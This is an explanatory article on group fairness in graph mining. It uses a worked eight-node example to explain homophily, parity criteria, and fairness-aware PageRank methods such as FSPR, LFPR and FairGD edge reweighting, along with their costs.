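# Group fairness in graph mining: PageRank, spectral clustering, node embeddings and graph neural networks

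## Graphs, protected groups and the parity criteria

Graph mining analyzes data about things and the links between them, such as people and their friendships or papers and their citations. Its algorithms rank the people in a network, divide them into communities, or predict something they have not disclosed. Group fairness requires an algorithm to treat groups, such as women and men, equally in some measurable respect. Computer scientists first defined it for tables of separate records, such as one row per loan applicant. They later extended these definitions to graphs, where the links create problems that do not arise in tables.

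### A graph of eight people

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The sum of row i is the number of neighbours of node i, called its degree.

An example graph has four red nodes, r1 to r4, and four blue nodes, b1 to b4. Every pair of nodes of the same color is joined by an edge, and each red node is also joined to one blue node (r1 to b1, r2 to b2 and so on). The graph has 16 edges, and every node has degree 4.

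```
     r1 r2 r3 r4 b1 b2 b3 b4
r1    0  1  1  1  1  0  0  0
r2    1  0  1  1  0  1  0  0
r3    1  1  0  1  0  0  1  0
r4    1  1  1  0  0  0  0  1
b1    1  0  0  0  0  1  1  1
b2    0  1  0  0  1  0  1  1
b3    0  0  1  0  1  1  0  1
b4    0  0  0  1  1  1  1  0
```

Here, a node's colour represents its sensitive attribute, such as gender or nationality, which defines the groups to be treated equally. Red nodes form the protected group, the group whose treatment is being examined.

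The graph shows strong homophily, the tendency of nodes to link to nodes of their own group. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, measure a group's homophily by adding up each member's links to its own group and dividing by the sum of the members' degrees. For red this is 12/16, or 3/4. If colour did not affect who links to whom, we would expect a value near the group's share of the nodes, which is 1/2.

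Homophily in real networks varies by attribute. Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Gender Social Ties around the World*, examined 1.38 trillion ties among 1.8 billion Facebook users and found gender homophily nearly everywhere, though less of it among people's strongest ties. Gender homophily is often slight. Across 50 campus Facebook networks, *Post-Selection Inference for Network Structure* (2026) reports clear homophily by class year and residence, but 19 of the 94 comparisons for gender went in the opposite direction. Homophily can also be negative for a whole network. On a scale where 0 means no preference, *Homophily Within and Across Groups* (2024) gives a sex homophily of −0.2 for friendships on the social network Pokec and 0.2 for Facebook users at Oklahoma. An analysis should therefore measure homophily in each graph rather than assume it.

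Many graph algorithms rest on a random walk, which moves at each step from its current node to one of the neighbours, all equally likely. The transition matrix P holds the probabilities of these moves, and its entry for the move from i to j is the adjacency entry divided by the degree of i. In the example, every edge therefore has probability 1/4, and a walk at a red node moves to another red node with probability 3/4. On a connected, undirected graph, the long-run share of time that the walk spends at a node is the node's degree divided by the sum of all degrees, so it depends only on the degrees. The review *Random walks and diffusion on networks* (2016) calls this result central. In the example, each node gets 4/32 of the time and each colour gets half.

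### Four tasks, four kinds of unequal treatment

**Ranking** orders nodes by importance. PageRank, the best-known method, scores a node by how often a random walk with occasional restarts visits it, and companies use such rankings to suggest whom to follow or hire. In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2021), Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues simulated directed networks of 2,000 nodes and ranked them with PageRank. A minority of 10% was under-represented near the top when the majority was strongly homophilic and at least as homophilic as the minority. A group under-represented in the top 5% was usually still under-represented in the top 80%. When the groups had equal size and equal homophily, the ranking could be fair, which fits the even split in the eight-node graph. The distribution of links partly explains why minorities rank low, since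 moderate homophily pushes a minority's share of all links below its share of the population in the model of *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017).

**Clustering** divides the nodes into communities with many edges inside them and few between them. A health programme on HIV or suicide prevention cannot visit everyone, so it may look for communities and work through their leaders. *FairSNA* (Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy, 2022), a survey of fairness in social network analysis, warns that methods that focus on large communities can leave out racial minorities and LGBTQ people.

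**Node embedding** computes a vector for each node so that nodes close together in the graph get similar vectors. A site can then recommend people with similar vectors to each other as friends. Saxena and colleagues cite a strong group bias in the recommendations from node2vec, a standard embedding method. Simpler measures of closeness show the same bias. In the friendship network of a Dutch school class with 17 girls and 9 boys, they removed about a tenth of the links and scored the missing pairs by the friends they had in common. Girl-boy pairs scored lower than same-gender pairs, so a recommender built on such scores would tend to restore same-gender links and leave out those between girls and boys.

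**Node classification** predicts a label for each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. The usual concern is credit scoring. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that lenders who use applicants' social networks discriminate against particular groups.

### What the links give away

Deleting the sensitive attribute does not ensure fairness, even with tabular data. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes this to redundant encodings, which are other features that predict the missing attribute. In a graph, the edges are such an encoding, and they are hard to delete because they are the data the algorithm analyzes.

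Suppose the colour of r1 is hidden. Three of its four neighbours are red, so the majority colour among them gives the right answer, and the same method works for each of the other seven nodes. If all eight colours are hidden, there are no neighbour colours to count, but the two blocks are still visible in the matrix. An algorithm can then treat one block worse than the other without any record of which block is red, and disclosing one node's colour reveals the colours of all the others.

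Links can reveal a protected attribute even when homophily is weak. At Amherst College, with almost equal numbers of women and men on Facebook, Altenburger and Ugander measured a homophily index of 0.55 for women and 0.51 for men, barely above chance, and friends were poor predictors of a student's gender. Friends of friends were considerably better predictors, there and across the other colleges in the data. Some people strongly prefer friends of one gender, whatever their own, so their friends tend to share a gender with each other even if they share that person's gender no more often than chance. *Taipan* (2026), which presents an attack that infers several sensitive attributes at once, observes that European data protection law demands the removal of attributes from a graph before publication, but that they can still be inferred from the links.

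A graph neural network repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* that this mixing can itself turn a harmless feature into a proxy for the sensitive attribute. In the German credit dataset, one feature had almost no correlation with the sensitive attribute at first but a high correlation after a few rounds of mixing. They then masked the four features most correlated with the sensitive attribute and trained a GCN, a common type of graph neural network. The gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions was 11.4 percentage points when they chose the four features by their original correlations, and 8.3 when they chose them by the correlations after mixing.

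It is less clear whether using the graph widens the gap overall. With nothing masked, the GCN had a larger gap on German than a network that ignored the edges (35.2 points against 29.3), and a slightly larger one on a second dataset, Credit. But the GIN, another graph network in the same comparison, had a gap of only 13.6 points on German. The leak occurs in these data, but its size depends on the model and the dataset.

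### Statistical parity and equal opportunity

Write Y for a node's true label, Ŷ for the predicted one and S for its group, and let the label 1 be the desirable outcome, such as a loan. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, demands equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Its violation is

ΔSP = | P(Ŷ = 1 | S = red) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = blue) |

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, demands equal rates only among the nodes whose true label is positive:

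ΔEO = | P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = red) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = blue) |

Both range from 0 (perfect) to 1, and neither formula includes the graph's edges. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) points out that such criteria cannot reflect the fact that most edges run inside the groups, which is one reason other graph tasks have their own measures. φ-fairness measures the share of PageRank score that a group receives, balance measures the mix of groups in a cluster, and representation bias measures how well a classifier can recover the group from the embeddings.

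The two criteria diverge whenever the groups differ in base rate, the share of members with a positive label. Let r1, r2, r3 and b1 have positive labels, so the base rate is 3/4 for red and 1/4 for blue.

| Selection | Red chosen | Blue chosen | ΔSP | ΔEO | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | r1, r2, r3 | b1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two per group, true positives first | r1, r2 | b1, b2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
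| Three per group, true positives first | r1, r2, r3 | b1, b2, b3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The perfect classifier fails statistical parity badly. Choosing two nodes from each group fixes that, but then only two of the three positive red nodes are selected, compared with the one positive blue node. No fixed choice of four nodes satisfies both criteria. Parity requires two per colour, so the share of positive reds selected is one third or two thirds, while the share of positive blues is zero or one, and the two can't be equal.

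With six places the conflict seems to vanish, as the last row shows. It has moved to the false positives: two of the three undeserving blues get a place and the one undeserving red does not. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work out the general rule from an identity that holds in each group:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

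Equalized odds is stricter and requires both the true and false positive rates to be equal across groups. If it holds, the selection rates can match only if the base rates are equal, or if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, in which case the prediction carries no information about the label. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so it can hold together with statistical parity if the false positive rates differ enough to offset the difference in base rates. In a mortgage example by Bargh and colleagues, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. A classifier that selects 30% of each group, including 70% of those in each who will repay on time, must also wrongly select 10% of the experienced workers who will not and 26% of the young workers who will not.

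Hardt and colleagues criticise statistical parity for rejecting the perfect classifier and for permitting careless selection in one group. For example, choosing b2 and b3 but not b1 would leave ΔSP at 0. Equal opportunity detects this, but it is only as reliable as the labels. Whether someone repaid a loan is a matter of record, but a label based on a firm's past hiring may reflect the firm's prejudice. Statistical parity requires no labels, which helps explain its use in practice, for instance in the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

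Two other families of definitions concern individuals rather than group rates. Individual fairness, proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes. Counterfactual fairness, proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), requires that a decision about a person be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to a different group.

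### Before, during and after the algorithm runs

Pre-processing changes the data before the algorithm runs. One method that Saxena and colleagues describe adds edges to the graph so that links depend less on the sensitive attribute. In the example, adding two blue neighbours to every red node would give each node three neighbours of each colour, and the vote that exposed r1 would end in a tie. However, eight of the graph's 24 edges would then be invented. Such methods also require the whole graph in advance, which is difficult for a social network that changes hourly.

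In-processing builds the requirement into the algorithm, for example as a penalty on ΔSP while a classifier trains. Saxena and colleagues found that most fair methods for social networks used in-processing. This approach requires access to the algorithm's internals, and a penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out as a hard constraint would.

Post-processing corrects an algorithm's output without changing the algorithm. Hardt and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group on an existing score. Choosing the two best-scoring nodes of each colour is also post-processing. Whoever applies the correction must know each person's group when the decision is made. Post-processing suits rankings and yes-or-no decisions better than embeddings, because anyone who already has the uncorrected vectors can train a new classifier on them.

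## PageRank with a set share of score for each group

PageRank, which Google first used to rank web pages, adds restarts to the random walk on a graph. At each step the walk restarts with probability γ, usually 0.15, and otherwise follows a link as the transition matrix P prescribes. The restart vector v gives the probability that a restart lands on each node. Ordinary PageRank makes all nodes equally likely in v. The score p(i) of node i is the long-run share of time that the walk spends there, and it satisfies

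p(i) = γ v(i) + (1 − γ) Σⱼ p(j) P(j, i)

The scores add up to 1. If a directed graph has a node with no outgoing links, the walk jumps from it to a random node. Restarts don't change the scores in the eight-node graph, where each node still scores 1/8 and each colour still gets half the total.

### Three definitions of a fair share

Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PageRank*, define fairness by the total score of the protected group. A PageRank algorithm is φ-fair if the red nodes together receive exactly the fraction φ of all score:

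p(red) = φ

Whoever applies the definition chooses φ. Setting it to red's share of the nodes gives a version of statistical parity for scores, and a higher value amounts to affirmative action. *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness* (2026) uses a one-sided version, in which a network is unfair to a disadvantaged group only if the group's share of the score is below φ. By default, φ is the group's share of the population.

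The definition does not specify how a group's score is divided among its members. Kariotakis and Konar (2026) point out in *FairRARI* that a set of scores can be φ-fair even if some nodes score zero.

Targeted fairness applies the same idea to a chosen set of nodes S, such as the authors who publish at one conference. The red members of S must receive a fraction φ of S's total score, but the total itself is not constrained. In the eight-node graph, let S contain r1, b1 and b2. Red then gets one third of S's score, so ordinary PageRank fails targeted fairness at φ = 1/2, although it is φ-fair at 1/2 on the whole graph.

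The third definition concerns personalized PageRank, in which every restart returns to the same node i. The resulting scores measure how close the other nodes are to i, and recommendation systems use them for that purpose. Let q(i) be the total score that red nodes receive when the walk always restarts at i. If i is itself red, q(i) includes an amount γ that comes from the restarts alone and has nothing to do with the links. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues therefore subtract it before they judge fairness. With s(i) = 1 for a red node and 0 for a blue one, the personalized scores of i are fair if

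q(i) − γ s(i) = φ (1 − γ)

Universal personalized fairness requires this of every node in the graph.

The eight-node graph fails this test at φ = 1/2. To compute q, note that a node's value is γ if the node is red (0 if it is blue), plus (1 − γ) times the average value of its neighbours. By symmetry all red nodes share one value, a, and all blue nodes another, b:

a = 0.15 + 0.85 (¾a + ¼b)
b = 0.85 (¼a + ¾b)

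The solution is a = 0.630 and b = 0.370. Without the restarts, a red node gives red 0.480 and a blue node gives red 0.370. The fair amount for both is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. Each node gives its own colour more than the fair amount, and the two biases cancel in the total. A site that recommended contacts from these personalized scores would steer people toward their own group even though its overall ranking was even between the groups.

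### When ordinary PageRank is unfair

Adding up the PageRank equation over all red nodes gives a formula for red's share:

p(red) = γ v(red) + (1 − γ) Σⱼ p(j) f(j)

Here f(j) is the probability that a step from node j lands on a red node. With uniform restarts, red's share of the score is below its share of the nodes exactly when the score-weighted average of f is below its share of the nodes. Homophily in both groups need not cause this. In the eight-node graph, f is 3/4 at red nodes and 1/4 at blue ones, and the average is 1/2. *Power-law hypothesis and (un)fairness of PageRank on undirected multi-type PAMs* (Borgs, Henning and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation of the same kind for growing undirected networks. If restarts are very frequent, all scores are nearly equal, and whether the minority gains or loses depends on the minority's fraction among each node's neighbours, averaged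 equally over all nodes.

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues used synthetic networks to test the effects of homophily and group size. Each new node is red with probability r and picks a node to link to, with popular nodes more likely to be picked. The link forms with probability α if the colours match and 1 − α if they differ. If it doesn't form, the new node picks again. Values of α above 0.5 produce homophily, and values below 0.5 produce heterophily, a preference for the other colour. In these tests, they counted an outcome as fair if red's share of score equalled its share of nodes.

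When both groups were equally homophilic (α of 0.7 or 0.9), the total was almost fair, with the minority getting very slightly less than its fair share, but the personalized scores were highly unfair. The eight-node graph shows the same pattern. When both groups were heterophilic, the majority got less than its fair share in both the total and the personalized scores, especially when the minority was small, because many majority nodes linked to few minority ones.

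The results changed when blue was neutral and only red had a preference. At every group size, a homophilic red group kept its score within the group, so blue lost score, while a heterophilic red group lost score to blue. Only neutral networks with groups of equal size were fair in both the total and all the personalized scores.

They also measured four real networks. The last two columns of the table show the number of links from each group to the other, divided by the number expected if colour had no effect. A value of 1 is neutral, and values near 0 mean strong homophily.

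| Network | Protected group | Share of nodes | Share of score | Cross-links, protected | Cross-links, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books (92 books on US politics, linked if bought together) | left-wing | 47% | 46% | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| Blogs (1,222 US political blogs) | left-wing | 48% | 33% | 0.284 | 0.036 |
| DBLP (13,015 computer scientists, linked if co-authors) | women | 17% | 16% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
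| Twitter (18,470 users, linked by political retweets) | left-wing | 61% | 57% | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Only Blogs has a large gap. Left-wing blogs linked to the other side at 28% of the neutral rate and right-wing blogs at less than 4%, so score flowed from left to right and little flowed back. By the formula above, a left-wing share of 33% means that a step from a blog chosen in proportion to its score landed on a left-wing blog only about 30% of the time. The size of the gap depends on how researchers prepare the data. Kariotakis and Konar used a version of Blogs with the same number of blogs but 16,717 links instead of 19,089, and found a left-wing share of 25%.

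In Books the total is nearly fair, but the personalized scores are sharply divided. Setting restarts aside, most left-wing books gave 80% to 100% of their score to left-wing books, and most right-wing books gave them less than 20%. In DBLP, where gender had little effect on who wrote with whom, most authors' personalized scores were fair. (The researchers inferred gender from first names with a software package, so the group labels contain some errors.)

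A fair total score also doesn't ensure that a group is fairly represented at the top of the ranking. In strongly homophilic networks, where Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues found an almost fair total, Espín-Noboa and colleagues found minorities under-represented in the top ranks (see the first section). Stoica, Litvak and Chaintreau (2024), in *Fairness Rising from the Ranks*, simulated directed networks of 1,000 nodes with a 30% minority. At moderate homophily, the minority was as disadvantaged in PageRank as in number of links through most of the ranking, and less disadvantaged only among the very top nodes. In real data, even this improvement was sometimes missing.

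Mathematical results on the highest-ranked nodes depend on whether links have a direction. *Attribute network models, stochastic approximation, and network sampling and ranking algorithms* (2023) proves that, in a model of growing networks with directed links, the number of nodes above a given PageRank score falls at the same rate in every group as the score rises, though the rates for degree differ between groups. Borgs and colleagues show that if links are undirected, the rates for PageRank can also differ, in which case the group whose numbers fall faster nearly disappears from the highest scores.

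### Changing where the walk restarts

The first of the two methods in *Fairness-Aware PageRank* is fairness-sensitive PageRank (FSPR). It keeps the transition matrix and changes only the restart vector. It relies on the fact that PageRank scores are a linear function of that vector. Solving the PageRank equation for p, written as a row vector, gives

p = vQ, with Q = γ [I − (1 − γ)P]⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Row i of Q holds the personalized scores of node i, so ordinary PageRank is an average of everyone's personalized PageRank, weighted by v. Red's share is the same average of the values q(i):

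p(red) = Σᵢ v(i) q(i)

An average lies between the smallest and largest values in it, so FSPR can reach φ if and only if some node has q(i) ≤ φ and some node has q(i) ≥ φ. In the eight-node graph, it can reach any φ from 0.370 to 0.630. For φ = 0.6, about 88% of restarts must land on red nodes. A target of 0.7 is impossible because red's share is only 0.630 even if every restart lands on a red node.

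A reachable φ can usually be achieved with many different restart vectors. FSPR chooses the one whose scores stay closest to the original PageRank scores p₀. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues call the sum of squared differences from p₀ the utility loss, and they solve this problem:

```
minimize     || xQ − p₀ ||²
subject to   Σ x(i) q(i) = φ
             Σ x(i) = 1
             0 ≤ x(i) ≤ 1 for every node i
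```

The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so a standard solver finds the best restart vector whenever one exists. In the solution for the eight-node graph at φ = 0.6, each red node scores 0.15 and each blue node scores 0.10, so the utility loss is 8 × 0.025² = 0.005.

Computing Q takes most of the time, because it requires either inverting a matrix as large as the graph or computing a personalized PageRank for every node. Checking whether φ is reachable is much faster, because computing all the values q(i) takes about as long as running PageRank once.

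FSPR guarantees only each group's total share of the score. It does not change the transition matrix P, so each node's personalized scores stay the same, and a graph that failed universal personalized fairness still fails it. Wang, Zhou and Gionis (2025), in *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting*, also object that the restart vector often cannot be changed freely, because in personalized PageRank it represents the user's interests. They prefer to change the weights of existing links.

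### Changing every step of the walk

The second method, locally fair PageRank (LFPR), changes the transition matrix so that a step from any node j lands on a red node with probability f(j) = φ. It also sends a fraction φ of restarts to red nodes and the rest to blue nodes, spread evenly within each colour. Several LFPR algorithms exist, and they differ in which red or blue nodes receive the extra probability.

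The neighbourhood version (LFPR-N) divides φ equally among a node's red neighbours and 1 − φ equally among its blue ones. If a node has no red neighbours, the red part is split equally among all red nodes in the graph, and likewise for blue. Fairwalk, an earlier method for computing node embeddings, uses a similar walk.

The neighbourhood version can put a lot of weight on one link. The paper's example is a node with one red and four blue neighbours, at φ = 0.5. Ordinary PageRank gives each neighbour 1/5 of the score that the node passes on, while the neighbourhood version gives the red neighbour 1/2 and each blue one 1/8.

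The residual versions avoid this by giving all neighbours the same amount, whatever their colour, and sending the remainder, called the residual, to the colour that is short. One formula for the residual is misprinted in the paper, but it is easy to derive. Suppose a node has n_R red and n_B blue neighbours, and the red fraction is below φ. Let each neighbour receive ρ and let the residual δ go to red nodes anywhere in the graph. Blue nodes receive score only as neighbours, and they must get 1 − φ in total, so

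ρ = (1 − φ) / n_B

The neighbours together receive (n_R + n_B)ρ, and the residual is what remains:

δ = 1 − (n_R + n_B)(1 − φ) / n_B = φ − (1 − φ) n_R / n_B

For the node with one red and four blue neighbours, ρ is 0.5/4 = 1/8 and δ is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1/4 = 3/8. Red gets 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2 and blue gets 4 × 1/8 = 1/2, as required. If the red fraction is above φ, exchanging the colours gives ρ = φ / n_R and a residual of (1 − φ) − φ n_B / n_R for blue nodes.

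There are three policies for distributing the residual. The uniform policy (LFPR-U) divides it equally among all nodes of the colour that is short of its share. The proportional policy (LFPR-P) divides it among them in proportion to their original PageRank scores, which favours nodes that are already prominent. The third, LFPR-O, searches for the division with the smallest utility loss. All three let the walk move between unlinked nodes, which amounts to adding edges to the graph.

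At φ = 0.5, the two approaches change the steps from node r1 of the eight-node graph as follows.

| Probability of a step from r1 to | Ordinary | Neighbourhood | Uniform residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| each of r2, r3, r4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| b1 (the only blue neighbour) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| each of b2, b3, b4 (no link) | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| any red node | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both changes fix the personalized scores. Not counting restarts, red nodes now receive exactly 0.425 from every node, whatever its colour. The overall ranking doesn't change, because the graph is symmetric and each node still scores 1/8.

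The two versions distribute r1's new score for blue differently. Under ordinary PageRank, r1 gives 0.109 to b1 and 0.087 to each of the other three blue nodes. The neighbourhood version raises these to 0.149 and 0.092, so about 70% of the increase goes to b1, the one blue node r1 already links to. The uniform residual gives 0.119 and 0.102, so most of the increase goes to the other three. For a site that recommends new contacts, the uniform residual does more to introduce people across groups, but it does so by recommending people with no direct link to r1.

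### Why local fairness is enough, and why nothing less will do

That locally fair algorithms are φ-fair follows in one line from the formula for red's share. Replace both v(red) and every f(j) by φ, and use the fact that the scores add up to 1:

p(red) = γφ + (1 − γ) φ Σⱼ p(j) = γφ + (1 − γ)φ = φ

LFPR can reach any target φ between 0 and 1 on any graph, but it needs the fair restart vector as well as the fair steps. With fair steps but uniform restarts, red's share of the score would be γ times its share of the nodes plus (1 − γ)φ. For women in DBLP and a target of 0.3, this is 0.15 × 0.17 + 0.85 × 0.3, or 0.28.

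Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues also prove that an algorithm is universally personalized φ-fair if and only if it is locally fair. (The equivalence concerns only the transition matrix, since personalized PageRank replaces the restart vector anyway.) One direction uses the same formula. If all restarts go to node i, then v(red) is 1 or 0 depending on the colour of i, so

q(i) = γ s(i) + (1 − γ) φ

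which is the definition of fair personalized scores.

For the other direction, suppose that every node's personalized scores are fair. The published proof inverts the matrix Q, but there is a shorter route through the rule that gave the values for the eight-node graph:

q(i) = γ s(i) + (1 − γ) × (average of q after one step from i)

By assumption, q is φ(1 − γ) + γ at every red node and φ(1 − γ) at every blue one. A step from i lands on red with probability f(i), so the average after one step is φ(1 − γ) + γ f(i). Putting this into the rule and cancelling γ s(i) and the factor 1 − γ leaves

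φ = φ(1 − γ) + γ f(i)

and therefore f(i) = φ. Since i could be any node, every step must be fair.

A recommendation system that gives every user a fair set of personalized scores, in the exact sense of the definition, must therefore use a walk that steps to red with probability φ from every node, however segregated that node's neighbourhood is. The condition f(i) = φ does not involve the restart probability, so changing that probability cannot make an algorithm universally fair or unfair.

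The eight-node graph at φ = 0.6 shows how much the two standards can differ. FSPR and the neighbourhood version of LFPR give identical scores, 0.15 for each red node and 0.10 for each blue node. But after the restart is subtracted, every node's personalized scores under LFPR give red the fair amount, 0.51, while the corresponding figures under FSPR are still 0.480 and 0.370.

### What fairness costs in score and rank

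Utility loss rises as φ moves away from red's original share. For comparison, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues also moved score directly from one group to the other, ignoring the links and keeping the total change as small as possible. This gives a lower bound on the loss, though perhaps no PageRank algorithm can produce these scores.

Which method comes closer to the bound depends on homophily, which helps FSPR and hurts LFPR. FSPR shifts restarts toward nodes whose personalized scores favour the group it has to promote, so it needs such nodes to exist. Books has plenty of them, and FSPR almost reached the bound there. The neighbourhood version of LFPR had a high loss on Books because it had to change the steps from almost every book, even though the group totals were nearly fair to begin with. The books linking the two political camps gained most. A left-wing book among mostly right-wing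 neighbours is often the only left-wing neighbour they have, in which case it receives all the score they pass to left-wing books.

FSPR does worst in neutral networks. If every node in the eight-node graph had two red and two blue neighbours, q would be 0.575 at red nodes and 0.425 at blue ones, and FSPR could reach only values of φ between these two. In two of the synthetic experiments, FSPR's loss peaked at α = 0.5, where LFPR had the least to correct.

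On DBLP, which is nearly neutral, FSPR's loss was close to the lower bound up to φ = 0.3 but rose steeply from φ = 0.4, because very few authors had personalized scores that gave women more than 0.4. A rough calculation shows why the limit is about 0.3. In a perfectly neutral network with 17% women, a woman's personalized PageRank would give women 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.17 = 0.29. To give women a much larger share, FSPR must concentrate the restarts on the few authors with unusually many female co-authors. At φ = 0.5, its restart vector favoured a handful of authors at the edge of the network, while the neighbourhood version of LFPR spread the score widely among women.

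The losses of the LFPR algorithms rose more smoothly. LFPR-O's loss was often close to the lower bound, but the algorithm is slow and is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Its optimization problem is not convex, so it tries random directions and keeps the best one. With a few hundred directions in each of a few hundred rounds, it runs PageRank tens of thousands of times.

A small utility loss can mean that the top of the ranking, where people look, changes little. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues listed the top ten DBLP authors at φ = 0.3, nearly double women's original share of 16%. Ordinary PageRank had no women in the top ten, and the highest-ranked woman, Elke Rundensteiner, was 22nd. FSPR kept the first eight authors from the original list and added Rundensteiner and the man who had been 11th. The neighbourhood version of LFPR put five women in the top ten, including Jennifer Widom,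 who rose from 38th to third.

Both lists come from scores that give women exactly 30% of the total, so both are φ-fair. A user who reads only the first page of results would see one woman in the first list and five in the second. Kariotakis and Konar later compared the methods at different depths of the ranking on several networks. They found that FSPR and LFPR often gave the protected group a share far above or below φ of the score held by the top-ranked nodes, and reached φ only further down the list.

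## Lowering the cost of fair PageRank

FSPR and LFPR both give a group a set share φ of the PageRank score, but FSPR needs a free choice of restart vector, and LFPR makes every step of the walk fair, sometimes by adding links. Two methods from 2026 try to change less. Wang and colleagues change only the weights of existing links, while Kariotakis and Konar keep the walk unchanged and constrain the scores.

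### Reweighting the existing links

Wang and colleagues keep the uniform restart vector and look for a new transition matrix that has a zero wherever the old one has a zero. Their fairness loss, for K groups with target shares φₖ, is the average squared gap between share and target:

L(P) = (1/K) Σₖ (p(group k) − φₖ)²

A loss of zero means φ-fairness, which is not always reachable because restarts limit each group's share of the score. A group receives its part of the restarts even if no step ever lands on it, and restarts still go to other nodes even if every step lands on the group. If a group has a fraction r of the nodes, its share must therefore lie between γr and (1 − γ) + γr. With γ = 0.15, a group with 10% of the nodes can get between 1.5% and 86.5%. The links can narrow this range, since a node with only blue neighbours cannot pass score to red ones. In the eight-node graph, every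 node has neighbours of both colours, so reweighting can give red any share from 0.075 to 0.925, while FSPR could only reach 0.370 to 0.630.

Their algorithm, FairGD, lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient gives the change in the loss as the weight of a link from i to j grows. For two groups it is proportional to

(p(red) − φ) × p(i) × q(j)

plus a term that is the same for all links out of i and has no effect. Here q(j) is the total score of red when the walk always restarts at j. If red has too little score, FairGD therefore moves weight toward the neighbours from which a walk most often reaches red nodes, and it changes the links of frequently visited nodes the most. After each step, the weights out of a node may be negative or fail to add up to 1. A projection replaces them with the nearest valid weights, by subtracting one amount from all of them and setting any negative results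 to zero.

For φ = 0.6 in the eight-node graph, all nodes start with the same score, so the first step moves the same amount of probability from blue to red neighbours at every node. A total shift of 0.068 per node is enough to reach φ. It raises the probability of stepping to a red node from 0.750 to 0.818 at red nodes and from 0.250 to 0.318 at blue nodes. LFPR would set both to 0.6. Wang and colleagues measure the change to the matrix by the root of the summed squared differences, relative to the original matrix. By that measure, the shift changes the matrix by 16%, and the neighbourhood version of LFPR changes it by 62%.

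The improvement comes from giving up fairness at each node. Red nodes now give their own colour a larger share than before. Without the restarts, red gets 0.580 of a red node's personalized score and 0.470 of a blue node's, while the fair share is 0.51. The gap between red and blue nodes is as wide as in the original graph.

Wang and colleagues also define a group-adapted loss, which computes L once for each group, with all restarts spread evenly over that group, and averages the results. At φ = 1/2, the eight-node graph has an ordinary loss of zero but a group-adapted loss of 0.017, because red gets 0.630 of the score when the walk restarts at red nodes and 0.370 when it restarts at blue ones. The AdaptGD algorithm minimizes the group-adapted loss.

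Group-adapted fairness differs from universal personalized fairness because its loss also counts the score that comes from the restarts themselves. A walk that steps to each colour with probability 1/2 is perfectly fair under the universal definition but has a group-adapted loss of 0.0056. A walk that always crosses to the other colour has a lower loss, 0.0016, because its extra crossings offset the score from the restarts.

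Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best weights. Wang and colleagues prove with a three-node example that the fairness loss is not convex, so gradient descent can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. The loss also does not penalize changes to the matrix, and a weight can fall to zero, which deletes the link. In a friendship network of 34 karate club members, the unrestricted algorithms removed many links within the group whose score they had to lower from 52% to 10%.

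A restricted version keeps each weight between (1 − δ)P(i, j) − ε and (1 + δ)P(i, j) + ε, but it can still reduce a link's weight to zero. With δ = ε = 0.1, the stricter of the two settings in the experiments, the lower limit is zero or less for any node with nine or more equally weighted links.

### How well reweighting works

Wang and colleagues tested targets from 0.1 to 0.9 on five networks. They compared FairGD with Fairwalk and CrossWalk, two node embedding methods that also reweight links, on all five networks, and with LFPR only on the networks with two groups. The last column of the table gives the average rank correlation between old and new scores within each group, where 1 means the order did not change.

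| Network | Fairness loss | Change to the matrix | Rank correlation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books (105 books, 3 groups) | lowest with FairGD | at some targets larger with FairGD than with Fairwalk or CrossWalk | near 0 for all methods |
| Blogs (1,224 blogs, 2 groups) | lowest with FairGD or a restricted version at most targets | smallest with FairGD and its restricted versions | FairGD 0.44–0.59, LFPR 0.55–0.62 |
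| MIND (2,269 news articles, 2 groups) | near 0 for FairGD and all the older methods | smallest with FairGD | FairGD 0.88–1.00, LFPR 0.79–0.82 |
| Twitter (18,470 users, 2 groups) | near 0 with LFPR; lower with FairGD than with Fairwalk or CrossWalk | about equal for FairGD and Fairwalk, larger for the rest | near 0 for all methods |
| Slashdot (82,168 users, 4 groups) | lowest with FairGD | smallest with FairGD | FairGD 0.22–0.25, Fairwalk and CrossWalk 0.12–0.15 |

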